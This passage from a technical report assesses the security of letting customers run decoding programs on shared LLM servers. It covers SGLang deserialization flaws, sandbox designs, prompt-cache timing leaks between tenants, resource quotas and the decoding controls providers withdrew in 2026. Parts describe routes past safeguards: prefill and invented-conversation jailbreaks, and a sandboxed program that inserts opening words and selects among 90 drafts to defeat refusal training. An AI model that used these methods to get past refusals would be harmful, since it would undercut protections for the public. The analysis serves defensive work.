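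Published accounts differ on which servers were at risk. According to the overview in CERT/CC's May notice, the flaw can be exploited only if SGLang's multimodal mode, which handles images and video, is on. Antiproof lists only the custom-processor option and a reachable generation endpoint as conditions. Snyk's *sglang@0.5.15*, a page in a commercial vulnerability database, agrees with Antiproof and requires multimodal mode only for the other two flaws in the notice. Text-only servers may therefore have been at risk too.

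One of those other flaws also involved pickle, in messages to the multimodal scheduler. The last flaw let an outsider write files anywhere the server process had write permission.

### Was it fixed?

Antiproof reported all three flaws to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March. CERT/CC dates its own notification to 2 April. By publication, it had received no reply and there was still no patch. It advised operators to keep the affected interfaces away from untrusted networks. That is reasonable for a company's private server, but a public provider that offers custom processors has to accept them from outside, so its only quick remedy would be to turn off the option.

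PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-535* (2026), an entry in the Python packaging community's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12 as affected. The entry, last updated on 1 July, names no fixed version, so it doesn't establish that 0.5.13 was safe. In August, when 0.5.17 was the newest release, Snyk still listed every version from 0.4.1.post7 onwards as vulnerable.

SGLang released version 1.0.0 on 4 December 2026. *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes two security fixes that developers merged into the main code but left out of the release. Neither fix concerns custom processors. Whether version 1.0.0 fixes CVE-2026-7304 remains unconfirmed, so operators should keep custom processors turned off on any server that outsiders can reach.

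Unsafe loading also appeared elsewhere in SGLang. In March, CERT/CC described two other network interfaces that loaded pickle data from outsiders, and a script for replaying crash records that loaded pickle data from files. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a similar flaw in a backup component for models spread across many processors. By then the maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default for messages between the server's own processes.

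Other serving software has had similar security problems. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache, which stores and shares KV caches. Outsiders could exploit the flaw if the operator had made an LMCache server reachable over a network.

These failures happened in code that receives requests, so even an excellent sandbox for decoding programs wouldn't have prevented most of them. But a service with failures like these is in a poor position to start accepting programs from thousands of customers.

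### Five kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ in where they put the barrier between a program and the machine. A barrier at the level of the programming language takes few resources to set up. One that imitates a whole computer takes more, but it lets the program reach less of the real machine.

| Method | What stands between the program and the host | Start-up cost | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
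| Language-level restrictions | Rules about which operations the code may use | Almost none | A forbidden function that the code can reach another way |
| Wasm | A compiler and a list of permitted functions | 10 to 81 ms in Pie, including the client's network trip | A compiler bug or a careless host function |
| System-call filter | A list of requests the program may make to the operating system | About that of an ordinary process | A flaw in the host's kernel behind a permitted request |
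| gVisor | A substitute kernel | That of a container, plus the substitute kernel | A flaw in the substitute kernel or in the host functions it uses |
| Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Up to about 125 ms | A flaw in the virtual hardware |

Language-level restrictions are the weakest option for a language like Python. SGLang's developers tried one for pickle, using a loader that refused objects on a list of dangerous ones. One of the July flaws let outsiders run code anyway because, as CERT/CC reported, the list was incomplete. Such lists are hard to complete in Python because ordinary objects hold references to their classes and modules, and code can often use those references to reach functions the list was meant to block. A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it has to be short enough for someone to check.

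A Wasm module has almost no permissions by default. Its memory is a single block, and every address it uses is an offset from the start of that block, so it can't address the model's weights or another customer's text. It also can't call the operating system directly. It has to declare the outside functions it needs, and it won't start unless the host supplies them all.

This protection depends on the compiler that turns the module into machine code. Pie and AICI both use Wasmtime, an open-source Wasm runtime. In 2023, its developers disclosed a critical compiler bug, CVE-2023-26489, that affected common x86-64 processors. The compiler calculated some addresses wrongly, so a malicious module could read and write memory outside its own block. The developers released corrected versions, but a provider that relied on Wasmtime alone would have been exposed until it installed one.

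A system-call filter restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program normally has to make such a request to open a file or send data. On Linux, seccomp lets the host reject all but a chosen set of these requests. The program can otherwise run at full speed, in any language. But the host's own kernel carries out the permitted requests, and a flaw in it can defeat the filter. Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2022, let attackers overwrite protected files using operations that typical container filters allowed.

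Decoding programs are unusually well suited to a strict system-call filter. They need some memory, a processor and a channel to the model server, which can handle network access for them. The filter could reject nearly all system calls not needed for these, including one that Dirty Pipe depended on.

Google's gVisor gives each sandbox a substitute kernel, written in a memory-safe language, which handles most of the program's requests itself. The substitute kernel runs under a filter, so an attacker normally has to compromise that kernel before attacking the host's. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor.

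Firecracker, which Amazon built for services that run customers' code on demand, creates a small virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. An attacker who takes over that copy still has to break through the virtual hardware to reach the host. But a 2019 flaw in Firecracker's virtual socket device, CVE-2019-18960, let code in the virtual machine corrupt memory in the Firecracker process outside it.

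Amazon's specification for Firecracker allows up to 125 milliseconds to start the guest system and about 5 megabytes of memory overhead for a small machine. Pie's largest test model generates roughly two tokens in that time. The delay would hardly matter to an agent that runs for minutes, but a code editor that launched a new program after every keystroke would feel slow. Memory could be a bigger constraint, since 896 virtual machines with 128 megabytes each could need 112 gigabytes.

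A provider could also combine these methods by giving each customer one small virtual machine and running all that customer's programs inside it as separate Wasm modules. New programs would start quickly, and a bug in Wasmtime would expose only that customer's own work.

### Why Pie uses Wasm

Gim and colleagues wanted to balance isolation, fast starts and portability on servers shared by many customers. They rejected ordinary operating-system processes for their weaker isolation, and containers because they start more slowly and use more resources. Embedded interpreters for small scripting languages such as Lua also isolate code less well, and often add a delay whenever a script calls a host function.

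These reasons are plausible, but the researchers give no measurements of the alternatives and don't discuss small virtual machines. An ordinary process with a strict filter would also contain code much better than one without.

To measure start-up time, the researchers changed a text-completion program so that it sent the client an acknowledgement before generating anything. They timed how long the client waited after asking for a launch, with up to 896 programs starting at once. The average wait was 10 to 50 milliseconds if the server already had the compiled program, and 35 to 81 milliseconds if the client had to upload the program and the server had to compile it. The launches are quick partly because Wasmtime reserves address space for up to 1,000 programs in advance.

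Once a program was running, the sandbox accounted for almost none of the 1.5 milliseconds that Pie added to each token on its largest test model. Passing calls between the program and the control layer took 0.001 milliseconds. The researchers estimated these figures by simplifying Pie's functions and measuring how much time each change saved with 32 programs running at once.

The test program did very little work of its own, since it only picked a token from a list. A program that parses a complicated grammar would spend more time inside the sandbox. According to Microsoft Research, well-optimised Rust code takes less than twice as long in Wasmtime as outside it, and is still 10 to 100 times faster than JavaScript or Python.

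Pie's results also suggest that a provider could use a stronger barrier without slowing generation much. Plain text completion makes about three calls per token, so if a virtual machine added 0.05 milliseconds to each call, it would add 0.15 milliseconds to the 66 milliseconds Pie takes per token. Beam search, which makes about 30 calls per output token, would take 1.5 milliseconds longer per token. Both delays are small compared with the risk of losing the weights.

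Customers can still write in Python when using Wasm. AICI runs a customer's Python script in an interpreter that is a Wasm module. The script can do whatever the interpreter allows, but the interpreter can't leave the sandbox. This provides much of the convenience of SGLang's custom processors without loading a customer's objects directly into the server.

As a second barrier, AICI runs each module in its own process, and the software that manages the modules can use a different operating-system account from the model server. A module that escaped from Wasmtime would still have only the permissions of that account.

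### Giving a program only the functions it needs

Most programs on a computer have ambient access, meaning they can try to open any file or contact any address, and the operating system decides whether the user's account allows it. In a capability-based design, a program starts with no such access. The host gives it specific capabilities, each of which identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The program can't request a file it has no capability for, because the request must include the capability.

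The code editor from the earlier sections might need four capabilities: running one particular model, using its own KV cache, reading the file of house conventions and sending text to the developer. If the host supplies no function for web requests, the program can't contact a website, regardless of what code it contains. A reviewer can check that by reading four lines of configuration instead of the whole program.

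AICI comes close to this design. Microsoft Research included parts of the standard system interface for Wasm, but nearly all those functions do nothing, with the main exception of one that lets a controller print debugging messages. Controllers can't start extra threads or read a clock, which makes it harder for them to learn secrets from small differences in timing.

Pie applies the same principle to GPU memory. When a program requests cache space, the control layer returns an opaque handle instead of a memory address. The control layer looks up the real location in a separate table for each program. The same handle can therefore refer to different memory in two programs, and a program can't reach another program's memory by guessing its handles. Programs run on the CPU and never need access to the GPU or its driver.

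Access to the web is much looser. Pie's function for fetching pages takes an address as text, and Gim and colleagues suggest capability-based input and output only as future work. The control layer makes the request for the program from inside the provider's network. Without further checks, a customer could use the function to reach internal services that outsiders can't contact.

SGLang had a flaw of this kind. Its server fetched images from addresses in customers' requests without checking where those addresses led. CERT/CC reported that outsiders could use this to reach internal services and secrets and read files on the server. One of the two fixes missing from version 1.0.0 blocks private addresses in media links, according to *SGLang v1.0.0 공개*. In Pie, a capability for one approved website would be safer than a function that accepts any address.

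Every function that the host offers runs outside the sandbox and must handle input from a possibly hostile program. Each of Pie's 42 functions must cope with impossible lengths, handles that no longer exist and calls in the wrong order. Pie's control layer also passes many calls to a separate Python process, which has to deserialise them. If that process used pickle and a program could influence the raw message, the provider could repeat SGLang's mistake even if the Wasm sandbox were sound. A data-only format would prevent this.

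### How NDIF runs researchers' code

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US research service that already runs outside users' code alongside large shared models. Researchers use it to study open models that are too big for their own computers. They write Python with the NNsight library, which lets them read or change a model's internal activations during a forward pass. This gives them deeper access to the model than Pie or Symphony does.

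In NDIF's original design, the server didn't run the researcher's Python. NNsight recorded the requested operations as a graph and sent it to NDIF as data. A graph could represent, for example, "take the output of layer 20, set these entries to zero, and save the result of the last layer". The server ran the model, carried out each operation when the forward pass reached the right layer, and returned the saved values. Several researchers could share one loaded copy of the model because their changes applied only to their own requests and didn't alter its weights.

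A graph of known operations is much easier to contain than a pickled function, since the server can reject unknown operations. But ordinary Python features, such as loops that depend on the model's output, are awkward to express as a graph. Newer versions of NNsight run the researcher's own Python alongside the forward pass, which makes the library easier to use but means the server needs stronger restrictions on the code.

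NDIF also risks less than a commercial provider. The weights of the models it hosts are already public, so stealing them would achieve little, and its users are mainly researchers. An escape could still expose their unpublished work or damage the server. A provider with secret weights could use the same graph design for simple tasks, such as blocking tokens or stopping at a certain phrase, and allow full programs only for customers who need them.

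### Harmful output from a well-contained program

A sandbox controls what a program does to the machine, but not what the program makes the model write through calls the provider permits. For example, a program that can only run forward passes and send text to the customer can't read a file, open a connection or touch another tenant's memory. It can still write the opening words of a harmful reply, let the model continue, repeat this for 90 drafts and send the customer the one it selects. The sandbox doesn't block this because every call is valid.

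Narrowing the permitted functions can help protect the model's last layer and the watermark, but the problem for refusal training remains if the customer can still insert text into the reply.

Security testing can miss a program that gets dangerous instructions from the model without breaking the sandbox. Testers typically look for ways to read forbidden memory, reach a blocked address or crash the host. The provider would need a separate test in which the attacker stays inside the sandbox and uses only the permitted functions, and would have to repeat it whenever it added a function or changed the model.

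## Interference and leakage between customers on the same hardware

A sandbox separates customers' programs from each other, but the programs still share a model, GPU memory and a scheduler. One customer can therefore slow down another, or learn something about another's text, without escaping the sandbox.

Providers put many customers on one GPU because it can advance a whole batch of replies in little more time than it takes to advance one. Gim and colleagues found that, with 128 programs running at once, Pie completed 5.6 requests per second when it sent each call to the GPU separately and 84.9 when it grouped them. Providers also save work by reusing cached results when several prompts start with the same text. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured this saving with a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds with nothing cached and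 32.8 milliseconds when the server already held the results for a 2,119-token opening.

### One table of logits for every customer

vLLM shows how much decoding code can reach on a shared server. After each forward pass, the server holds the logits for the whole batch in one table, with a column for every token in the vocabulary. In vLLM's design document, each request has one row. A logits processor should change only the rows of requests that have switched it on, but this is a convention. The processor receives the whole table and can write anywhere in it.

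An accidental bug in one customer's processor can corrupt another customer's output. Suppose row 4 belongs to the insurer whose schema allows only "approve" and "deny", and row 5 belongs to a hospital. If the processor's author miscounts by one, the hospital's software receives "approve" in the middle of a patient summary. This mistake is easy to make because, in the current interface, vLLM reorders the rows at every step, and a request can have several rows when the server checks several guessed tokens at once. The processor has to use a map from the server to match rows with requests.

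A processor could also apply one customer's rule to the next customer's reply if it fails to overwrite old settings. It keeps the settings for each request in a numbered slot, which vLLM reuses for a later request. vLLM doesn't notify the processor when a request ends, so the processor must overwrite the slot whenever a new request arrives.

The current interface also gives processors a read-only view of the tokens in the batch, including the prompts. This stops a processor from changing the text through that view, but not from copying it. An operator who installs a processor is therefore trusting its author with every customer's conversations.

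A server could run a customer's decoding program more safely by copying that customer's rows out of the score table, passing only those rows to the program, and writing the result back. Each row takes about half a megabyte with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per score. The server would lose some of the speed it gains from processing the whole table in one operation.

Pie separates customers in a similar way, because each program has its own address space and receives only the probabilities for its own text. The GPU processes several customers' calls together, but only Pie's own software handles the mixed batch. Programs can still share cached text by name, and names can be easy to guess, so a provider would need to check who may import what.

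### What response times reveal

Response times can reveal what another program's memory contains, even if no program can read that memory directly. If all customers of a vLLM or SGLang server share its cache, an unusually fast first token suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

How much this reveals depends on what the observer already knows. By default, vLLM 0.26.0 matches text in blocks of 16 tokens, and Addagada calculates that a completely unknown block has about $10^{83}$ possible values. But many business prompts follow a template in which only a name or account number changes. An eight-digit account number has only $10^8$ possible values, and checking whether a particular number is in the cache takes a single request, even if the blocks are larger.

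In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services leaked information in this way. They measured response times at 17 providers in September and October 2024. To check whether customers shared a cache, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, up to 25 times in some tests, and then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for completely new prompts. The two groups should look alike if there is no shared cache.

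They compared the groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which doesn't assume that response times follow any particular distribution. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_t \big(F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within time $t$ when the cache could have helped, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ is the share for new prompts. If 80% of the first group and 45% of the second arrived within 200 milliseconds, $D$ would be at least 0.35. Gu and colleagues set the false-alarm threshold at one in 100 million and made it stricter when they ran several tests on the same service. With 250 timings per group, $D$ had to be at least about 0.28.

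The audit found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of its text-embedding-3-small model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies had documented. The timings also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, which the company hadn't published.

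Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding service. A negative result did not rule out caching. DeepSeek's responses showed cache hits, but the test found no significant difference in their timing.

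The researchers couldn't turn the leak into a practical way to read other people's prompts. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each guess entered the cache, which spoiled later measurements. Attacks have worked much better in the laboratory. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks on an unprotected SGLang server. All three need only ordinary customer access. One, which identifies a hidden token among 467 candidates, succeeded 92.4% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter model but only 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-parameter one. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit is easier to notice. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on a commercial service, perhaps because they were looking for long shared prompt openings, and caching those saves noticeable time on any model.

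A decoding program could measure timing differences more precisely than a remote customer because it runs close to the GPU. AICI gives programs no clock, but a program with web access could use an outside server to time its work. Pie reduces the problem because its programs share cached text only by exporting and importing it. Its response times still reveal how busy the server is, though that is usually much less sensitive than a customer's prompt. The overhead of a call to Pie's inference layer ranged from 10 to 300 microseconds, depending on how many programs were running.

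### Separate caches and delayed replies

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. A server can do this without dividing up its memory by adding a secret value for each customer, called a salt, to the fingerprints it uses to find cached text:

$$h_0 = H(\sigma, B_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, B_j)$$

Here $B_j$ is a block of tokens, $\sigma$ is the customer's salt, and $H$ is a function that turns its input into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes them all. Two customers with different salts therefore get different fingerprints for identical text and can't use each other's cached results. vLLM has a setting for this.

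Estimates differ on how much separate caches slow responses. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Yan and Zhang found that separate caches raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model when 500 simulated users sent public prompts. Both could be right for different services. Companies that each use their own instructions would lose little of the benefit, but a service that puts the same long instructions before every customer's message could lose much of it.

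Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private text begins, so customers can still share the standard instructions before it. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that the first token would take 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the saving from full sharing. Addagada extrapolated that figure from measured times and tested the protection only in simulation. vLLM's existing setting can add the salt only at the start of the prompt. The server also needs to know where the private text begins, which is harder when a customer's program assembles its own context.

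Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the cache shared but hides the time that caching saves. It counts how many different continuations customers try after a sensitive opening. From the second continuation onwards, it holds back the first token until about 97% of uncached requests would have produced their first token, then delays the rest of the reply by the same amount. The GPU can do other work during the delay. In the tests, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 0.4% of the time, and the median time to first token for public traffic stayed within 1.5% of an unprotected server's.

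Mirage has to identify sensitive openings, and it does not delay the first attempt. One undelayed attempt is little help to someone who needs thousands of guesses, but it is enough to check for a known account number. Mirage also applies the delay at the gateway, where replies leave the server. A decoding program gets its results before that point, so a provider would have to delay the results of forward passes instead.

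### Programs that use too much

The largest model in the Pie tests takes up about 16 of its GPU's 24 gigabytes. Each token in its KV cache takes about 131 kilobytes, so the remaining memory has room for roughly 60,000 tokens at most. One program with 30 separate drafts of 2,000 tokens could fill it. Ordinary programs branch too, and one of the Yale tests allowed up to 32 branches, but a program that splits every draft in two would have 1,024 drafts after ten rounds. In Symphony, copies of a cache share memory until the drafts diverge, so a program might use little extra memory when it branches and then grow quickly.

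Even servers that accept only prompts and settings have had trouble limiting what one request can use. NVD's *CVE-2025-32381* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in XGrammar, a library that enforces grammars during decoding. XGrammar kept compiled grammars in memory for reuse without limit, so many small requests with different schemas could eventually fill the machine's memory. The developers fixed this by capping the cache's size, according to OSV's *GHSA-389x-67px-mjg3*, a record in an open-source vulnerability database. OSV's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j* (May 2025) reported that an invalid text pattern in a request could crash a whole vLLM server.

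vLLM had no upper limit on how many replies one request could ask for, so a single request could exhaust the server's memory before it reached the scheduler, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reports that vLLM also had no time limit on compiling customers' patterns, so one request could hang a worker process indefinitely. vLLM fixed this in version 0.24.0 but overlooked the same problem in another grammar component, which it fixed in version 0.26.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes another vLLM flaw, which let one client's requests crash a worker and stop the service for everyone until it restarted.

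vLLM's developers could fix most of these flaws by adding a limit to a particular setting. That approach wouldn't work for decoding programs, because a customer can write a new loop that uses too much memory or time in a different way. A provider would need to limit a program's total use of the processor, GPU and memory, whichever functions it calls.

### Budgets and quotas

Wasm makes it fairly easy to stop a program that never ends. Wasmtime, which Pie uses, can give each program a budget of instructions, called fuel, and stop the program when the fuel runs out. It can also interrupt a program after a set time, which usually slows normal execution less than counting fuel does. Neither limit measures GPU use, so the control layer would have to count the tokens in each forward pass separately.

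A memory quota should account for how long a program holds memory as well as how much. An agent that keeps 10,000 tokens in the cache while it waits a minute for a website occupies about 1.3 gigabytes of GPU memory. Gim and Zhong propose that Symphony move a waiting program's cache to the CPU's memory and bring it back when the reply arrives. A provider could also charge for each token-second of GPU memory to give developers a reason to release text they no longer need.

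Quotas have to apply to each customer as well as each program, or one customer could launch 100 programs that each stay within the per-program limit. GPU time needs both kinds of quota too. If a batch has room for 128 calls and one program submits 100 drafts, that program could take 78% of the batch while 28 other programs get one place each.

Pie lets programs set priorities for their queues of calls. When a batch is too large, calls from lower-priority queues wait first. If the scheduler compares priorities across customers, every customer has a reason to mark all their work as urgent. A fairer scheduler would apply these priorities only within each customer's work, divide a full batch evenly between customers, and let busy customers use any places the others leave empty.

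### Who loses when memory runs out

When memory runs out, Pie ends the newest programs first, so customers can lose work because of another customer's memory use. Suppose the cache holds 60,000 tokens. An old program uses 50,000, and four newer programs from other customers use 2,000 each, which leaves 2,000 free. If the old program requests another 5,000, Pie ends the two newest programs to make room, and the two customers running them lose their work.

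The rule has some advantages. It is simple, older programs often have more work to lose, and the oldest program can finish as long as it fits in memory. Ending the largest program instead could repeatedly interrupt long, legitimate jobs. But a hostile customer could start a program early, fill most of the memory and never finish. Ending a program can also cause problems outside the server, for example if an agent has placed an order but hasn't yet recorded it.

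Per-customer quotas would let the provider refuse the old program's request and leave the newer programs alone. Memory could still run out if the quotas total more than the GPU can hold. For such cases, Gim and colleagues suggest giving some programs priority or moving part of the cache to the CPU's memory, which takes time but preserves every program's work. If the provider still had to end a program, it could choose the one furthest above its customer's fair share and give it a moment to save its progress.

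### Dedicated hardware

Giving a customer its own GPU and model server removes most of these problems. The logits table contains only that customer's requests, the cache holds no one else's text, and a runaway program mainly affects the customer who wrote it. The cost depends on how busy the customer keeps the GPU. In the Pie test, batching increased throughput about fifteenfold because many requests were available at once, and they could all have come from one customer. A large company with steady traffic would therefore lose little by having its own GPU. A small customer would pay for hardware that was often idle, so a shared GPU with separate caches and quotas would usually make more sense.

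## What providers allow now and the case for allowing more

Sandboxes, quotas and separate hardware would make customers' decoding programs safer to run, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been giving customers less control over decoding. During 2026, both companies withdrew simpler controls that their earlier models had accepted.

### Decoding control in December 2026

The table shows where customers could and couldn't use each kind of control in early December 2026.

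| Control | Where it works | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6.2; Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models |
| Logit bias | Part of the request format at Weights & Biases | Anthropic, which had never offered it as of 2024 |
| Logprobs | Some earlier OpenAI models | GPT-6.2 |
| Assistant prefill | Claude 4.5 and earlier models | Claude Opus 4.6 and later models |
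| Forced tool calls | OpenAI's function-calling interface; Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Schemas | OpenAI; Claude Fable 5.2 for most customers | Claude Fable 5.2 for organisations that manage their own encryption keys |
| Grammars | OpenAI's custom tools | Grammars that OpenAI's server finds too complex |
| Custom code in a request | SGLang, if the operator turns it on | vLLM |

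Support for logit bias is the hardest to confirm. OpenAI doesn't list it among the settings that developers must remove for GPT-6.2. But according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for a setting can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so developers have to test it. Weights & Biases, which hosts open-weight models, includes a logit bias field in its request format, but some of those models may not apply it.

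Services can also accept a setting but ignore it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models, does this with temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 there gets an ordinary reply and could easily assume the setting worked.

### The controls withdrawn in 2026

Anthropic's clearest safety reason for restricting customers' control over output concerns prefill. In 2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefill as a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. Anthropic withdrew prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) describes prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse" in earlier models.

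Customers can still send Claude an invented conversation in which it appears to have cooperated with a harmful request. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 vulnerable to this too, though less so than other models. A complete invented turn gives the customer less power than an unfinished one, because the model starts a new reply and has another chance to refuse.

Prefill is also disappearing as older models are retired. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the last models to accept prefill, for retirement on 30 November.

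The next change affected sampling settings. Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, returns an error if a customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. In its migration guidance, Anthropic recommends prompting instead and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models, but gives no reason for the change. In August, it also removed the three settings from its Python library. The change may help preserve Claude's watermark, which non-default settings can remove on some older models, but Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason.

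In September, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 stopped accepting forced tool calls. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* justifies this on quality grounds. Fable 5.1 always thinks before it answers, and a forced call would skip that stage, so the model would reason inside the tool's arguments and make them worse.

Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives no reason for the same restriction, but Opus 5.5 also always thinks, so the explanation probably applies to it too. The explanation fits Sonnet 5.5 less well because customers can turn off that model's initial thinking. The restriction leaves Claude free to decline in an ordinary message. Customers can still turn on strict tool use, which makes the arguments match a schema if Claude decides to call the tool.

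OpenAI tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and logprobs for GPT-6.2, also without giving a reason. GPT-6.2 has no equivalent of the old "none" and "minimal" reasoning levels, so developers who used them must switch to "low". A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum reported that several earlier reasoning models accepted temperature and top-p with reasoning turned off (*New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*). OpenAI may therefore have dropped the sampling settings along with the option to turn reasoning off, but a forum post is weak evidence.

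Removing logprobs makes it harder to extract parameters or distil the model, whether or not OpenAI intended this. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests for logprobs had already started failing on an earlier model, GPT-5.2, though the same requests had worked a few days before and still worked on GPT-5.1.

Both companies have also made it harder to edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic introduced its rule on preserved thinking to hinder distillation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops the model's earlier reasoning after such edits, but its developer guide doesn't explain why.

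These withdrawals suggest that reasoning models have changed what providers want to support, more than that providers consider a temperature setting dangerous, so not all of them should be read as safety measures.

### Reliable software

The strongest commercial case for decoding control is that software needs predictable output. If each step of a 20-step task returns the right format 99% of the time, all 20 steps will do so only about 82% of the time. A prompt can make each step more reliable, but a schema enforced during decoding can guarantee the format of a completed answer.

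Schemas have replaced prefill for many of its uses, and Anthropic recommends them as the substitute. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with either model and must check the format in their own code.

Providers can also meet some needs with narrower features. For example, Anthropic's inference hooks send each prompt from a company's staff to the company's own security server, which can block the prompt before Claude starts work. This lets companies add a custom check without giving them any control over tokens.

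In October, Anthropic added workflows to Claude Managed Agents. For a job such as reviewing hundreds of documents, an agent can write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic's server runs the program in the background. Workflows give customers some of the coordination they could get from Pie, but the program only directs the agents. Anthropic's decoder still chooses their tokens, and each agent can still refuse.

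Customers who want to search among unfinished replies, manage the KV cache or invent a sampling rule have no such substitute for a custom decoding program. These customers would gain most, so a provider considering decoding programs should ask how many of them it has.

### Research and independent audits

A temperature of 0 never guaranteed exact reproduction, so losing the temperature setting matters less for that purpose than it might seem. But researchers also change the temperature to study how a model's behaviour varies. For example, Larsen's comparison of refusals at four temperatures couldn't be repeated on GPT-6.2 or Claude Opus 5.

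A stable model is at least as important. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and requests to it now return an error. Researchers can apply through the company's External Researcher Access Program to keep using it and check earlier findings against the same model.

Logprobs would help auditors most with rare failures. Suppose an auditor samples $n$ replies to a prompt and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful replies is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ of about $3/n$. After 3,000 harmless replies, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 replies would usually pass this test, but a busy service running it would produce such failures every day.

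With the model's probabilities, the auditor could instead take a particular harmful reply $y$ and calculate how likely the model is to write it in answer to prompt $x$:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One forward pass over a text gives the probability of each token, which is enough to calculate the probability of the whole text, even if it is one in a billion. This covers only that exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, so auditors would still need to sample. The service would also have to return probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which is more than the short lists of logprobs that OpenAI used to offer.

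*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs miss problems they could find with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. A decoding program would provide only a small part of that access. It could use probabilities and test how the model continues a given text, but it couldn't inspect activations or retrain the model. The paper therefore supports special access for auditors more strongly than it supports decoding programs for all customers.

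Anthropic's own tests show why outsiders might want more access than the public service provides. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with an automated auditor, a model that carried out about 2,400 investigations. It let the auditor write the start of Claude's replies because doing so helped somewhat in getting Claude to describe itself. Customers, including outside auditors who use the public service, can no longer do this.

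Anthropic also told the model that scored the investigations to exclude behaviour after a partial prefill from many of its measures, because customers could no longer misuse Claude in that way. This is reasonable as long as prefill remains unavailable. If Anthropic introduced decoding programs that could insert text, it would have to count those cases again, and the published scores would be of little use for judging the new service.

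### The argument from open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and choose its tokens however they like. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) notes that people who run these models themselves can disable outside filters, and that the capability gap between open and closed models has narrowed. Hostile users therefore already have full control over some capable models, so restrictions on closed models may mainly inconvenience honest customers.

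This argument is strong for tasks that open models already do well. Suppose the best open model could help with 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, and a closed model could help with those 60 and ten more. Restricting the closed model would do little about the first 60, but it could matter a great deal for the other ten, which might be the most dangerous. The benefit of restricting closed models shrinks as open models catch up, and grows again whenever a provider releases a much stronger model.

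Reflection AI used four high-end GPUs to serve its 501-billion-parameter model in the tests described earlier. A hostile customer of a hosted service doesn't need to buy or rent such hardware, or know how to run it.

Open models also reduce the harm that restrictions do to honest users. A company that needs its own search method can often use an open model, and a researcher can use one to study decoding in general. An auditor who wants to know how a particular closed model behaves can't use an open model instead, so the case for giving auditors access is stronger than the case for giving it to everyone.

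A provider is also responsible for its own service because it runs every forward pass and can refuse, record or stop a program, whereas a developer can't take back weights it has published. If a program causes harm, the fact that the customer could have used someone else's model is a weak defence. This responsibility doesn't justify every restriction. A provider should still be able to explain how taking a control away from customers reduces harm, particularly if honest customers depend on it.

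### Designs between a prompt and a full program

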